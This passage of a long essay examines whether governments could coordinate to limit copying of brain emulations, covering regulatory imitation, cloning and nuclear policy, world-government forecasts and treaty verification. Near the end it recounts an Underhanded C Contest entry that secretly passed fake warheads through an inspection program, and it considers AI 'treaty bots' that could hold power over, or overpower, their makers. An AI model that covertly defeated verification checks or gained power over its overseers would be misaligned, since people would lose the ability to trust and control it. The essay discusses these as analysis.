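Some of the examples are weaker than they look. Aviation has a treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944. Countries have to accept one another's aircraft certificates under it only if the certificates meet common minimum standards, so a country with looser rules could find its airlines shut out abroad. New Zealand broke with the usual approach to radio in 1989 by creating tradable rights to frequencies, and other countries later held auctions. In the pandemic, Sweden kept its primary schools and most of its shops open, and British researchers began infecting volunteers with the virus in 2021.

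The pandemic provides some of the best evidence that governments imitate one another. Sebhatu and colleagues (2020) studied when the mostly rich OECD countries closed schools, banned gatherings and took similar steps. Most did so within about two weeks of one another in March 2020, and the timing depended strongly on what other countries had already done.

### Why governments might end up with the same rules

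Hanson's preferred explanation is a shared culture among the world's elites. Influential people in different countries talk until they reach a consensus, and regulators who depart from it lose standing. He compares this to a band of foragers, who gossip about a problem until they agree, then all go along to avoid losing status. Everyone nominally has a say, but prestigious people have much more influence. Experts get their way when elites don't care about the subject. Otherwise, elites overrule them or pick the experts they like. If he is right, policy should vary more over time than from place to place, as it did in 2020.

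Regulators also have their own reasons to be cautious. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, a research group that studies how societies respond to new technologies, points out in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023) that people blame regulators for approving something harmful but give them little credit for approving something useful. People also rarely hold regulators responsible for benefits that never arrived. Hanson adds that a regulator gets far more blame for a failure if other countries had chosen differently.

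In an invented example, a government gains 2 units by permitting a new technology. It expects to lose 1 unit in blame for accidents if most other countries also permit the technology, but 5 units if it is alone. If the others permit it, the government gains 1 unit overall by permitting it too. If the others forbid it, permitting it would leave the government 3 units worse off, so it forbids the technology as well. Either policy can last worldwide without a treaty, because no government benefits from switching alone.

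In the earlier ten-country example, each country gained by copying ems no matter what the others did. Here, fear of blame removes that temptation, but only while the blame outweighs the gain. If the technology were worth 6 units instead of 2, a government would go ahead alone.

The economist John Nye suggested to Hanson that the order in which countries adopt a technology also matters. At first only a few countries can use it, and they write the first rules. By the time others catch up, those rules are widespread, and cautious regulators hesitate to depart from them. This could happen even if elites don't agree on whether the rules are good.

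In *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger, who did AI Impacts' case studies, gives a reason why one country's rules can matter even if no other country copies them. He argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities. Such clusters are hard to build, so if regulation destroys one, it usually does not reappear abroad. Other countries then have little new technology to adopt, even if their own rules allow it.

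Pressure from great powers explains only part of the similarity in regulation across countries. It cannot explain why a country like Italy would close its reactors, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty provides for its members to receive help with nuclear power. Such pressure also has little to do with rules on radio.

Governments may also reach the same policy independently because it is a good one. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives the extreme example of eating sand, which the whole world avoids without any agreement because almost nobody wants to do it. A commenter on Hanson's post thought that most regulation would drift towards best practice. Hanson argues in the post, however, that many common policies are not obviously right, and that regulators sometimes all change course at once without strong new evidence. That is a fair objection to explaining the pandemic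 case this way, though in early 2020 the evidence was changing daily.

### World society theory

Sociologists had described this kind of similarity long before Hanson. In *World Society and the Nation-State* (1997), Meyer, Boli and colleagues argued that governments take their institutions and aims from worldwide models of a proper state, which international organisations and professionals spread. They wrote that if an unknown society were discovered on an island, one could predict, without knowing anything about its culture, that it would soon have ministries, a census, modern schools, formal rights for its citizens and a seat at the United Nations.

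Their evidence includes women's enrolment at universities, which rose rapidly everywhere at about the same time. If economic need explained the rise, developed countries should have been far ahead, and if local culture did, enrolment should have risen much more in Western countries than in Islamic ones. School systems are a more specific example. In the 1950s, statisticians at UNESCO, the UN's education agency, needed comparable figures, so they reported enrolment for six years of primary school and three years each of junior and senior secondary. Many countries later organised their schools that way, generally without checking whether it suited them.

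The school example is hard to explain without copying. The enrolment figures are weaker evidence of copying, because a common cause such as smaller families could have raised enrolment in many countries at once.

Hanson thinks regulators conform because they fear losing status or taking the blame. In the world society theory of Meyer and colleagues, governments mostly follow a script for how a modern state behaves. They often follow it only on paper, which Meyer and colleagues call "decoupling", because creating a ministry of education, for example, is easier than building schools. A limit on em copying could spread in the same way and achieve little, because a government could pass the standard law and never inspect a data centre.

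### Cloning and gene-edited babies

Human cloning fits Hanson's description well. About 70 countries prohibit reproductive cloning, creating a baby with the same genes as an existing person. UN members failed to agree on a treaty and settled for a non-binding declaration in 2005. The United States has no federal ban, yet as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person there or anywhere else.

Heritable genome editing means changing the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm and using it to start a pregnancy, so that the child's descendants inherit the change. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96. The table shows how those 96 treat edited embryos.

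| Policy | Starting a pregnancy | Laboratory research only |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 75 (5 allow exceptions) | 23 (4 allow exceptions) |
| Explicitly permitted | 0 | 11 |
| Unclear, or no policy | 21 | 62 |

Countries agree much more about gene-edited babies than about laboratory research. This could reflect a consensus driven by moral feeling, but countries could also have reached the same judgement independently, since only the first case involves a child who might be harmed. The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024) reported that no country had yet approved heritable editing.

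Some of the bans come from a treaty. Most European Union countries have ratified the Oviedo Convention, which prohibits heritable editing, but Canada and Australia banned heritable editing through their own laws. The counts also cover only the text of the policies. Replying to a critic of the survey, Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) said they had not tried to predict how courts or legislatures might apply or change those policies.

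In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV, and a third edited child followed. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment. China's rules already forbade such pregnancies but set no criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

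China, a great power, punished one of its citizens for breaking a rule that no treaty obliged it to enforce, and then made the rule stricter. Lack of skill doesn't explain this restraint, since in January 2018 Chinese researchers had announced the first monkeys cloned from body cells.

The temptation to clone people was probably small, though. The researchers had implanted embryos in more than 60 surrogate monkeys to get two infants that survived, and few governments would accept such losses in women and babies. Grace lists human cloning and editing among technologies that would make countries more competitive but that hardly anyone pursues. The advantage would take about twenty years to arrive because the children would first have to grow up, whereas a copied em could start work at once.

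The rule also failed at first, because He Jiankui's experiment produced three edited children before the authorities stopped him. These children don't affect anyone else's wages or security, but the cheating em clans in the earlier example would.

### Nuclear power

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) describes how differently countries have treated nuclear power. France built enough reactors after the 1973 oil crisis to supply about 70% of its electricity. Italy voted against nuclear power after the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and closed its last plants by 1990. In 2011, 94% of Italian voters rejected a plan to build new ones. Germany made its final decision to phase out nuclear power after the Fukushima accident that year.

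The United States never banned nuclear reactors but made them very expensive. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts blames increasingly strict safety rules, some of which changed while reactors were under construction. Weak growth in electricity demand after 1973 also led utilities to cancel orders. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, finished in 2023 and 2024, together cost about $35 billion.

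China, by contrast, had nearly 60 reactors in operation by 2025 and about 30 under construction, close to half of all those being built worldwide. Between 2005 and 2024, about as many reactors closed worldwide as opened, but roughly half of the new ones were in China, so the number in the rest of the world fell by nearly 50.

This is poor evidence for a worldwide consensus of regulators. Korzekwa concludes from the same cases that norms are mostly local, as France and Italy show. The Western slowdown may still have harmed the technology, despite China's programme. Nuclear power's share of world electricity has fallen from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%, and costs have risen since 1970 in most countries, though not in South Korea. Building fewer reactors also meant fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

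Chinese engineers have recently revived two reactor designs that other countries abandoned. In 2023 China began commercial operation of a reactor fuelled by small spheres, a design that German engineers developed in the 1960s. It also started a small experimental reactor cooled by molten salt, based on one that American researchers ran in the same decade. A competitor did eventually take up what other countries had given up, as Hanson's puzzle suggests it should, but only after about fifty years.

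### How strong the temptations were

AI Impacts studied nuclear power in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looked for cases where someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back out of concern about harms that would not directly affect them. For promising cases, the project estimated how much value people gave up and why.

Researchers have investigated three cases. In nuclear power, they estimate that some countries gave up billions or tens of billions of dollars a year. Geoengineering, which here means scattering particles in the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, might prevent damage worth $1–10 trillion a year for a thousandth of that amount. Scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments, partly on the grounds that nobody has shown them to be safe. Trials that deliberately infected volunteers might have brought forward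 covid vaccines by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but nobody ran one until several vaccines had been approved.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists further possible cases, including human genetic engineering, but the group has not investigated them. Because the group looked only for examples of restraint, its list cannot show how common restraint is. Heninger writes that most technologies face no bans or crippling regulation, and that effective bans take concerted effort.

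Korzekwa mainly doubts that anyone stood to gain enough to be tempted. Faster vaccines would have been worth a great deal to society, but Pfizer might have earned little more by selling them a month earlier. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits millions of people who pay the power company nothing for it. There is also no obvious way to charge the people who would benefit from geoengineering. He estimates that someone could have earned anywhere from about $10 billion to $1 trillion.

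An em's owner would collect its wages directly, and a state could tax those wages, so ems would be much more tempting than any of these three technologies. In the terms of the earlier example, the gain might be 6 units instead of 2.

Informal restrictions may work better before a technology exists. Heninger argues that stopping innovation is much easier than stopping the spread of an existing technology, because copying a working design takes less skill and its benefits are obvious. Governments might therefore delay the first em by restricting brain emulation research, but still fail to limit copying afterwards. Most of the worldwide pauses he cites lasted about 50 years, and he finds much less evidence about pauses of 1,000 years.

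### Hanson's later warnings about strong governance

Since 2020 Hanson has increasingly written about coordination as a danger. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he treats the convergence of national policies as informal global governance alongside bodies such as the United Nations. He grants that global governance could suppress war and deal with worldwide problems, but warns that it could also entrench a tyranny or make one mistake fatal for everyone. He also raises the risk of "rot", because large software systems, bodies of law and empires seem to grow rigid with age until something replaces them. He asks whether a world government would decay in the same way, with no competing system left to replace it.

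He also worries about the success of futarchy, a form of government he invented in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he suggests that societies competed so much in the past partly because their governments were too weak to manage things any other way. Better institutions could reduce competition, and with it the cultural evolution that keeps societies viable.

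In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson writes that a world government has long seemed to him "pretty likely eventually". He thinks today's forms of government could not run one and that it probably would not last long, but that a futarchy might do much better. He worries that if the futarchy's goal were to preserve itself and please its residents, it could stop rivals from arising while its culture drifted towards extinction.

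Hanson does not withdraw his em forecast in any of these posts, and he can reconcile them with it. He thinks elites have returned to forager attitudes because people feel rich and safe, and in his 2020 post he expected those attitudes to decline in an age of em. In *Staying Like Foragers* (2026), he expects less forager-like civilisations to replace the present one. In October 2026 he added that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people find new ways to adapt. If so, strong informal coordination would be a feature of the present period of wealth, and his baseline would describe the poorer, more competitive period after it.

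To test the link with foragers, he asked three language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods and classify them. For the past century, 89% of the changes that could be classified went in the forager direction, compared with 37% for 1400–1726. This is weak support because the models both chose and classified the changes, and it does not show that wealth caused the shift.

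Separating the two periods leaves the transition between them unexplained. Ems become poor only after somebody allows them to be copied freely. If the present civilisation still exists when the first em arrives, rich humans with the cautious attitudes Hanson describes will decide whether to allow it. In his 2026 post he says that such people have consistently "greatly over-regulated" dangerous technologies, including nuclear power, genetic engineering and AI. This is hard to reconcile with his 2007 remark that regulation is usually light. A forecaster who accepts the later judgement should expect many governments to restrict ems at first, and in similar ways.

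Hanson could still argue that the restrictions would not last, because a country would gain far more by defecting to get an economy that doubled every month than by defecting to get cloned babies or cheaper electricity. The blame that keeps regulators in line today might not be enough to restrain a government that could make such a gain, or that feared a rival was about to. Even 50 years of restriction would then only postpone the low wages he forecasts.

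## The growth of states and forecasts of a world government

No country could defect from a world government, whereas national regulators who imitate one another can change course. Some scholars expect a world government eventually, because political units have grown larger for thousands of years. If they are right, a forecaster who assumes a divided world has to explain why that growth will stop, or why competition will decide the outcome before a world government forms.

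### Bostrom's singleton hypothesis

In *What Is a Singleton?*, Bostrom says a singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A government of the Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. His "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He calls this an open question but thinks it "more likely true than not".

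Part of his case is historical. Hunter-gatherer bands gave way to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and there are now regional alliances and international governing bodies. Extrapolating this trend leads to a singleton. He also thinks that a country with a decisive technological lead could stop others from catching up, and that a catastrophe could persuade people to accept a singleton. The League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. But he notes that encryption could make central control harder and that people might resist a singleton if its costs outweighed its benefits.

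Chiefs and kings could tax the villages they absorbed and punish those that rebelled. International bodies are the latest step in this sequence, but the United Nations cannot tax or punish a great power. Such bodies continue the trend only if they eventually acquire the powers in Bostrom's definition. He also sets no date for a singleton, so his hypothesis could be true even if one arrives long after the first em.

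### Carneiro's and Taagepera's projections

In 1978 the anthropologist Robert Carneiro projected that the number of independent political units in the world would fall to one around 2300. He estimated that there were fewer than 200,000 around 9000 BC and that the number rose as the population grew, peaked at 600,000 around 1000 BC, and then fell. He explained the decline by competitive exclusion, the ecological principle that species living off the same resources cannot coexist indefinitely. On this view, states compete until only one remains. In a later lecture, *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, Carneiro called the trend "irresistible".

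His date implies a very fast decline. If the number of units had fallen at a constant rate from 600,000 to about 200 today, it would have halved about every 260 years and would reach one around the year 4000.

Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, reports Carneiro's figures and offers a different measure. A plain count treats Monaco and Russia alike, so Rein Taagepera, a political scientist, used an "effective number" of states that gives large ones more weight:

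N = A²/(a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + …)

Here A is the world's land area outside Antarctica, and a₁, a₂ and so on are the areas of individual states. Four equal states give N = 4, while one state with 70% of the land and three with 10% each give N ≈ 1.9. Small states barely affect the result, which helps because historians often know little about them. Taagepera took the areas mainly from historical atlases, and made a second series using populations.

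By area, he estimated that the effective number fell from perhaps a million before the first states to 24 in 1995. His best-fitting curve is

N = 1300e^(−0.0019t)

where t is the year AD. N halves about every 365 years and reaches 1 around 3800. The population curve reaches 1 around 4300. The two should meet, since a state with all the land would also have all the people, and adjusting them slightly so that they do gives a date of about 4000.

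The margin of error is wide because past values differ from the area curve by up to a factor of ten. Dividing the curve by ten puts the date at about 2600, and multiplying it by ten puts it at about 5000. Taagepera concluded that a world state was highly unlikely before 2600, even briefly.

The data also contain errors. Taagepera's *Size and Duration of Empires* (1978) allowed for a 10% error in each area. But Book and Sword's *A Correction on Lists of Empires* (2020), from a history blog, reports that others have proposed big changes to at least eleven of the 60 or so empires on his lists and small changes to two more. Most of the disputed areas differ by about half depending on who measured them. Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera’s Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) adds that he relied on research from the 1970s and earlier, and that later researchers added eight empires to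 his list. Errors of this size matter little in a decline from a million to 24, although the million is also a rough guess.

Taagepera and Miroslav Nemčok's 2024 book, *More People, Fewer States*, updated the projections. Its chapter *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* again uses the effective number, and *How Top States Have Become Larger* extrapolates the top state's share of the world's land and people. The table compares these projections with earlier forecasts, including two by Raoul Naroll and Marano that Taagepera reported.

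| Forecast | What it extrapolates | When one state would rule the world |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll, 1967 | The record of past empires | Even chance by 2200 |
| Carneiro, 1978 | Number of political units | About 2300 |
| Marano, 1973 | Area of the largest empire | About 3500 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number of states | 3800 by area, 4300 by population |
| *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, 2024 | Effective number of states | 3700 by area, 5000 by population |
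| *How Top States Have Become Larger*, 2024 | Top state's share of the world | 4400 by area, 5300 by population |

The forecast dates for a world government span more than three thousand years, although the forecasts all extrapolate from much the same history. Naroll's date was early partly because he assumed that there would always be a state at least as large as the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991. Taagepera and Nemčok consider a world state highly unlikely much before the year 3000, but they stress that projections are not predictions and that the number and size of states have often changed drastically within a single century.

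### Why states grew

A curve fitted to the past is more credible if someone can explain what produced it. Taagepera thought the largest empires had grown in three spurts. The first, around 2800 BC, came with cities. Rulers had not yet learned to delegate power without losing it, so distant governors tended to become independent princes. The largest empires of this period reached about 650 km from the centre, roughly a week's ride for a messenger.

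Around 600 BC the Medes and Persians built an empire much larger than earlier ones. Taagepera attributes its size to relays of messengers and to officials whose power the ruler could withdraw. The third spurt in the size of states began around 1600, when European technology advanced faster than the rest of the world could adopt it. The telegraph later cut the time for sending a message around the world from months to hours.

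If technology caused the spurts, a 5,000-year average is a poor guide to when the next one will come. A fourth spurt could bring a world state much earlier than the date extrapolated from the curve. But rulers have been able to send messages worldwide within hours for about 150 years, and in that time the largest empires have broken up.

Measuring states by area also overstates how far political unification has gone. Taagepera points out that many record-breaking empires grew by claiming steppe, desert or tundra where few people lived. States have now divided up nearly all such land, so a new record would require taking territory from other states or merging with them.

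Measured by population, the world has unified much less. The effective number of states had already fallen to about 5 around AD 100, when Han China and Rome ruled a large part of humanity. In 1995 it was 15, so people were more politically divided than in AD 100. China's share of the world's population had fallen from 37% in 1800 to 21% in 1995.

### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

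During the Cold War, international relations theorists mostly took the absence of a world state for granted, according to an article on Democracy Without Borders. The political scientist Alexander Wendt challenged this assumption in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003). He defined a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, which could leave national governments in charge of most other matters.

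Wendt's mechanism combines a human motive with a pressure from outside. People and groups want others to recognise them as equals, and will fight if others refuse. Without a common authority, states also keep developing more destructive weapons, so these fights become more costly. He expects this to push the world through five stages, each unstable in a way that leads to the next:

1. In a **system of states**, nobody accepts anyone else's right to exist, so states conquer one another.
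2. In a **society of states**, they accept one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars.
3. In a **world society**, they expect to settle disputes peacefully, but nobody has to protect the victim of an attack.
4. Under **collective security**, they defend one another, but any state can withdraw.
5. In a **world state**, they can no longer withdraw.

Wendt had become known for arguing that states' own ideas and practices determine what life without a common authority is like. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005), Vaughn Shannon objected that an inevitable outcome leaves too little room for choice, because leaders could decide not to take the next step. Wendt held that people's choices matter along the way, although the demand for recognition increasingly constrains them.

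Realists, who see international politics mainly as a contest for power, also object that the strongest states already have others' respect and would lose most by giving up their armies. Wendt's theory depends on weaker groups becoming so dangerous that refusing them equality would do the strongest states more harm than granting it. This could happen, but nuclear weapons have so far made rivals more cautious and have not led them to merge. North Korea, for example, used its bomb to protect its independence.

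Since 1945, groups seeking recognition have usually wanted states of their own. Wendt can answer that they need to become states before they can join a larger one as equals. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, because both the creation and the merger of states would count as progress towards a world state.

### How the same history supports opposite forecasts

A forecaster can reach almost any conclusion by choosing what to count and when to start.

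| What the forecaster tracks | Over the long run | Since the early or mid-twentieth century |
|---|---|---|
| Largest state's share of land | Rose from about 0.1% in 3000 BC to 13% | Fell by half, from 27% in 1920 |
| Effective number of states, by area | Fell from perhaps a million to 24 | Rose from 9 in 1925 |
| Plain number of states | Fell from 600,000 in 1000 BC to about 200 | Rose from about 50 |
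| A single ruler of the world | Never | Never |

The increase from about 50 to 200 states since the Second World War comes from a description of the Belfer Center's *No More States*. This somewhat overstates the growth if it starts from the 51 founding members of the United Nations, because they did not include the defeated powers or most neutral countries. Still, the increase is as easy to extrapolate as Carneiro's decline. If the number of states kept doubling every 40 years, there would be more than 20,000 by 2300, when Carneiro expected only one.

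Neither projection is sensible, because most of the new states came from the break-up of colonial empires, which can happen only once. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* argues that decolonisation partly hid a continuing trend towards larger states. Taagepera's area curve supports this. It gives an effective number of states of about 29 for 1995, but the actual number was 24, so the world was still slightly more concentrated than the trend implied. The British Empire had been unusually large, and its collapse brought the world back towards the trend.

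Measured by population, the curve gives about 6 for 1995, but the actual number was 15. Someone who thinks population matters more than land area can therefore reasonably conclude that unification has stalled.

The most pessimistic reading of history counts only world states. Assadi observes that no state has ever ruled the whole world, just as no organism has absorbed all other life, at least since life began. But for most of history nobody had the technology to govern the world, so early history is weak evidence of what people can do now. The modern period is more informative, and no power has conquered all its main rivals during it. *Global State Formation* describes modern leading powers as rising and falling within a system of states, whereas earlier regions often had one empire that ruled the centre. It still predicts a global state in the long run.

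Which measure to use depends on the question. Fewer, larger states would make a treaty on em copying easier, since Barrett's model allows full cooperation only among small groups when the stakes are high. Taagepera's area curve falls to six around 2830, about a thousand years before it reaches one. But an effective number of six can include many small states, and one of them could host a fast-growing em economy. To prevent low wages without a treaty, a government would have to rule every place that could run ems on a large scale.

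### Routes to a world government

Assadi considers two ways a world government could form, and expects they would probably mix in practice. In one, national elites gradually hand over power. Global bodies today mostly offer or withhold benefits, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with help for civilian nuclear power. If they could use force against countries that defied them, they would be a world government.

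It is easier to imagine nearly every country agreeing than all of them, so a world government might have to coerce the last few. Mathias Koenig-Archibugi's *The Universal Republic* (2024) examines whether a democratic, federal world state is feasible. According to a review on Democracy Without Borders, he uses opinion surveys to ask whether people's beliefs would be an obstacle. Public support would help, but governments would still have to give up their armies, and earlier attempts to limit armies have usually failed.

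The second route is conquest after uneven growth. Assadi estimates that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. A similar change could take a country from 15%, roughly the share of China or the United States, to 95%. By the takeover formula used earlier, a country whose economy doubled every month while others did not grow would reach 95% in less than seven months. Hanson's em economy could therefore create the world government that his baseline leaves out. The outcome depends on how far ahead the first country is, because several countries might start growing quickly at about the same time.

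Stagnation could have the same effect more slowly. If one group of countries kept growing at 2% a year while its rivals stopped growing, its share of world output would take about 230 years to rise from 15% to 95%. Wealth might also matter less than weapons. If only one nuclear power learned to block missiles, it might conquer the others without being much richer.

Britain's experience is a reason for caution about forecasts of a world government. At its peak it ruled about 27% of the world's land, more than any other state in Taagepera's data, but it never came close to ruling its main rivals. A country with a large lead may also prefer trading with other countries to ruling them.

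Assadi also warns against considering only the powers and ideas that exist today. Someone in the year 600 who wondered whether one state would ever rule the Middle East and North Africa would probably have thought about Persia and the Byzantine Empire. By about 720, the Islamic Caliphate had conquered most of that region and land beyond it. Taagepera's figures put its area at 11 million square kilometres, almost twice that of Han China, the largest lasting state before it.

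Some medieval Christians, early Muslims and twentieth-century communists hoped to unite the world, and a new movement might do better. But new ideas can also divide people. Nationalism helped to break up the Ottoman, Austro-Hungarian and European colonial empires, and few people in 1700 would have foreseen this.

### Whether a world government would last

Large states have not become more durable as they have grown. Taagepera studied 78 that had risen and declined, and the median one kept more than half its peak area for 130 years. Only 16 lasted 300 years or more. However, all of these states had neighbours, which a world government would not have.

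The economist Bryan Caplan thinks this difference would matter most under totalitarian rule. In extracts from a book chapter on Econlib (2005), he notes that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Germany's ended in military defeat, while the Soviet Union and China became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asks whether this was luck or inherent in such regimes.

Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes depend on finding successors who still believe in the system. If a regime shuts out the rest of the world, its technology and economy fall behind those of freer rivals, which puts it in danger. If it opens up enough to keep pace, its future leaders see how people live elsewhere and may lose faith. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma, because there would be no freer country to fall behind or learn from. Caplan therefore regards movement towards world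 government as the great political danger.

North Korea fits this argument poorly. The Kim family has passed power down twice since 1948, despite having a far richer and freer South Korea next door. Rivalry may still be a useful check on average, but it has not been enough there. One reader of Caplan's post also pointed out that dictators often justify their powers by citing foreign enemies, and a world government would have none to cite.

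Bostrom applies a similar argument to bad government in general. When a single state adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, and successful countries offer a model for reform. None of this could happen under a bad singleton. He suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it to reduce this danger. The absence of other countries would also help a singleton preserve a limit on em copying, since there would be no example of how much richer free copying might make it.

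A world government could still break up from within. The Caliphate lost Spain in 756 and North Africa by about 800 as provinces broke away, and by 945 the caliphs had lost all political control. The Mongol Empire, the largest before the British, split among its rulers' relatives. Having no outside rivals might even make a split more likely, because provinces would no longer need the centre to defend them. Bostrom thinks a singleton, such as a world government, could last forever if surveillance and other security technology let it stop every internal challenge.

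Without such permanence, a world government might have little effect on the very long run. Assadi points out that one lasting a million years would still cover only a tiny fraction of the time left before the Earth can no longer support life. If about a billion years remain, the fraction is one in a thousand. Once the government dissolved into competing states, selection would resume.

A temporary world government could change the future permanently only if something it did outlasted it. For instance, it might leave its successors with technology that made territory easy to defend, so that each could limit copying without fear of conquest. But if it only banned ems and then collapsed, the successor states would probably still know how to make them, and each would again have reason to copy ems before its neighbours did.

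## Whether new technology would make coordination easier

Past treaties, cartels and empires depended on human officials, who forget things, take bribes, change their minds and die. Hanson's forecast concerns a world in which people can copy minds like files. That technology might give governments much better ways to check on one another and bind themselves to agreements. If so, past failures would be a poor guide to how well they could coordinate.

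Computers already help people coordinate without a central authority. Assadi's example is the internet, where separately owned networks pass traffic to one another under a common routing protocol that nobody can force them to use. But the internet is an easy case, because a network that ignores the protocol mostly cuts itself off. A limit on copying ems would be harder to maintain, because some countries could gain by breaking it.

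### Inspections that reveal only one fact

Coe and Vaynman found that arms inspections often fail because inspectors learn too much. Assadi suggests that cryptographic methods could help, such as zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. A friend wants to prove that their colours differ without telling him which is which. He puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them, and shows them again. She then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

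A government might use similar mathematics to prove that a data centre's records show no more ems than a treaty allows, without revealing the ems' identities or work. But the proof would cover only those records, so other countries would still have to search for hidden data centres.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to a computer, report whether it found a violation, and then discard its memories of the inspection. Both sides could study its source code beforehand. If it could answer only yes or no, a year of daily inspections would leak at most 365 bits, or about 46 characters of text. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide.

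### A program that defeated a warhead inspection

Such an inspection is only as reliable as its software. The Underhanded C Contest invites programmers to write C code that looks harmless but secretly misbehaves. In 2015 its organiser worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, on a disarmament problem.

In the scenario Assadi reports, two countries have agreed to inspect each other's warheads before dismantling them. A detector measures each object, and a program compares the result with a measurement of a trusted object. To protect the weapon's design, the program shows inspectors only a yes or no for whether the two measurements are similar enough. Contestants had to write a program that would pass its tests and then accept fakes, so that a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

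Linus Åkesson, a Swedish programmer, won the Underhanded C Contest with a program that changed how many bytes of the measurement it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. The organiser called the code "completely innocent, simple, short and readable" in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*. The Initiative added that there were no standards at the time for writing or reviewing arms control software.

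The contest probably makes cheating look easier than it would be under a treaty. Åkesson's code had to look harmless to a reader, while a rival government could spend years testing treaty software. Lennart Heim, who studies AI governance, told Assadi that the trick might have failed in a language that allows mathematical proofs of what a program does, but that two countries could still misinterpret what they had proved. But Åkesson's program had one simple task, and software that enforced a whole treaty would have many more places to hide a flaw.

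### Machines that enforce treaties

A "treaty bot" is a machine that rivals build to enforce an agreement between them, so that neither can back out. Bostrom and Shulman think many treaties would need a bot with at least human-level intelligence, because it would have to judge what counts as a breach.

They describe two ways for distrustful countries to get a bot they both accept. The countries could build it together, but each must be able to find any flaw the other slips in. Or the less skilled country could design it and the more skilled one could inspect it. This makes a hidden trick less likely to succeed, but the less skilled country may be unable to build a good enough bot. The bot would also need some power over its makers, such as control of their chip supplies. If it could overpower all of them, it would be close to a world government.

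Software could also hold the deposits that Hovi and his collaborators proposed for environmental treaties. Assadi notes that escrow services without a central operator already exist, though their typical users are criminals, such as ransomware gangs. Countries would no longer have to trust a foreign bank, but the software would still need a way to detect breaches. A fixed deposit also deters less if the gain from cheating grows quickly. For example, if a country deposits a hundred times what it could gain in its first month of illegal copying, and the gain doubles every month, it exceeds the deposit after seven months.

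Bostrom and Shulman expect AI to help more with enforcing agreements than with reaching them. Better advice could still prevent some mistakes. Assadi suggests that in 1914 the German, Russian and Austrian leaders expected a limited war, and might have kept the peace if they had foreseen a total one. Reliable lie detectors could let a leader prove how far he was willing to go, which would reduce the problem of private information that Fearon described. But technology could also improve deception, and Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident about whether detection or deception will improve more.

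Greater wealth might make people easier to bargain with, too. Assadi quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argues that richer people have more to steal but gain less satisfaction from each extra dollar, and that the second effect is stronger. In Hanson's forecast this would apply to the humans who own the em economy, but much less to ems living near subsistence, who would still value each extra dollar highly.

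### Copies that share one purpose

Carl Shulman had argued much earlier, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), that ems could coordinate far better than people do. He considered groups of related ems whose members would give up their lives for the group's aims, and called such a group a superorganism.

A superorganism could save an em's state when it was most alert, make a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The superorganism could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best one as a template and delete the rest. Ordinary ems would resist deletion, but some people already hold views that might let them accept it. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives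 if a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere.

When wages are near subsistence, such an advantage could be decisive. In a hypothetical example, an ordinary em does work worth 1.2 on hardware that costs 1 to rent, and a superorganism gets twice as much work from the same hardware. The superorganism adds copies until the price of work falls to the point where each copy only just covers its rent. An ordinary em then earns 0.5 and cannot pay for its hardware.

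Superorganisms would also find it easier to restrain themselves, because their members start with the same values and the group can delete each member before experience changes it. A superorganism with a rare skill could therefore limit its own copies and keep its price high without any law. As with Hanson's families of copies, this would work only until a rival offered the same skill.

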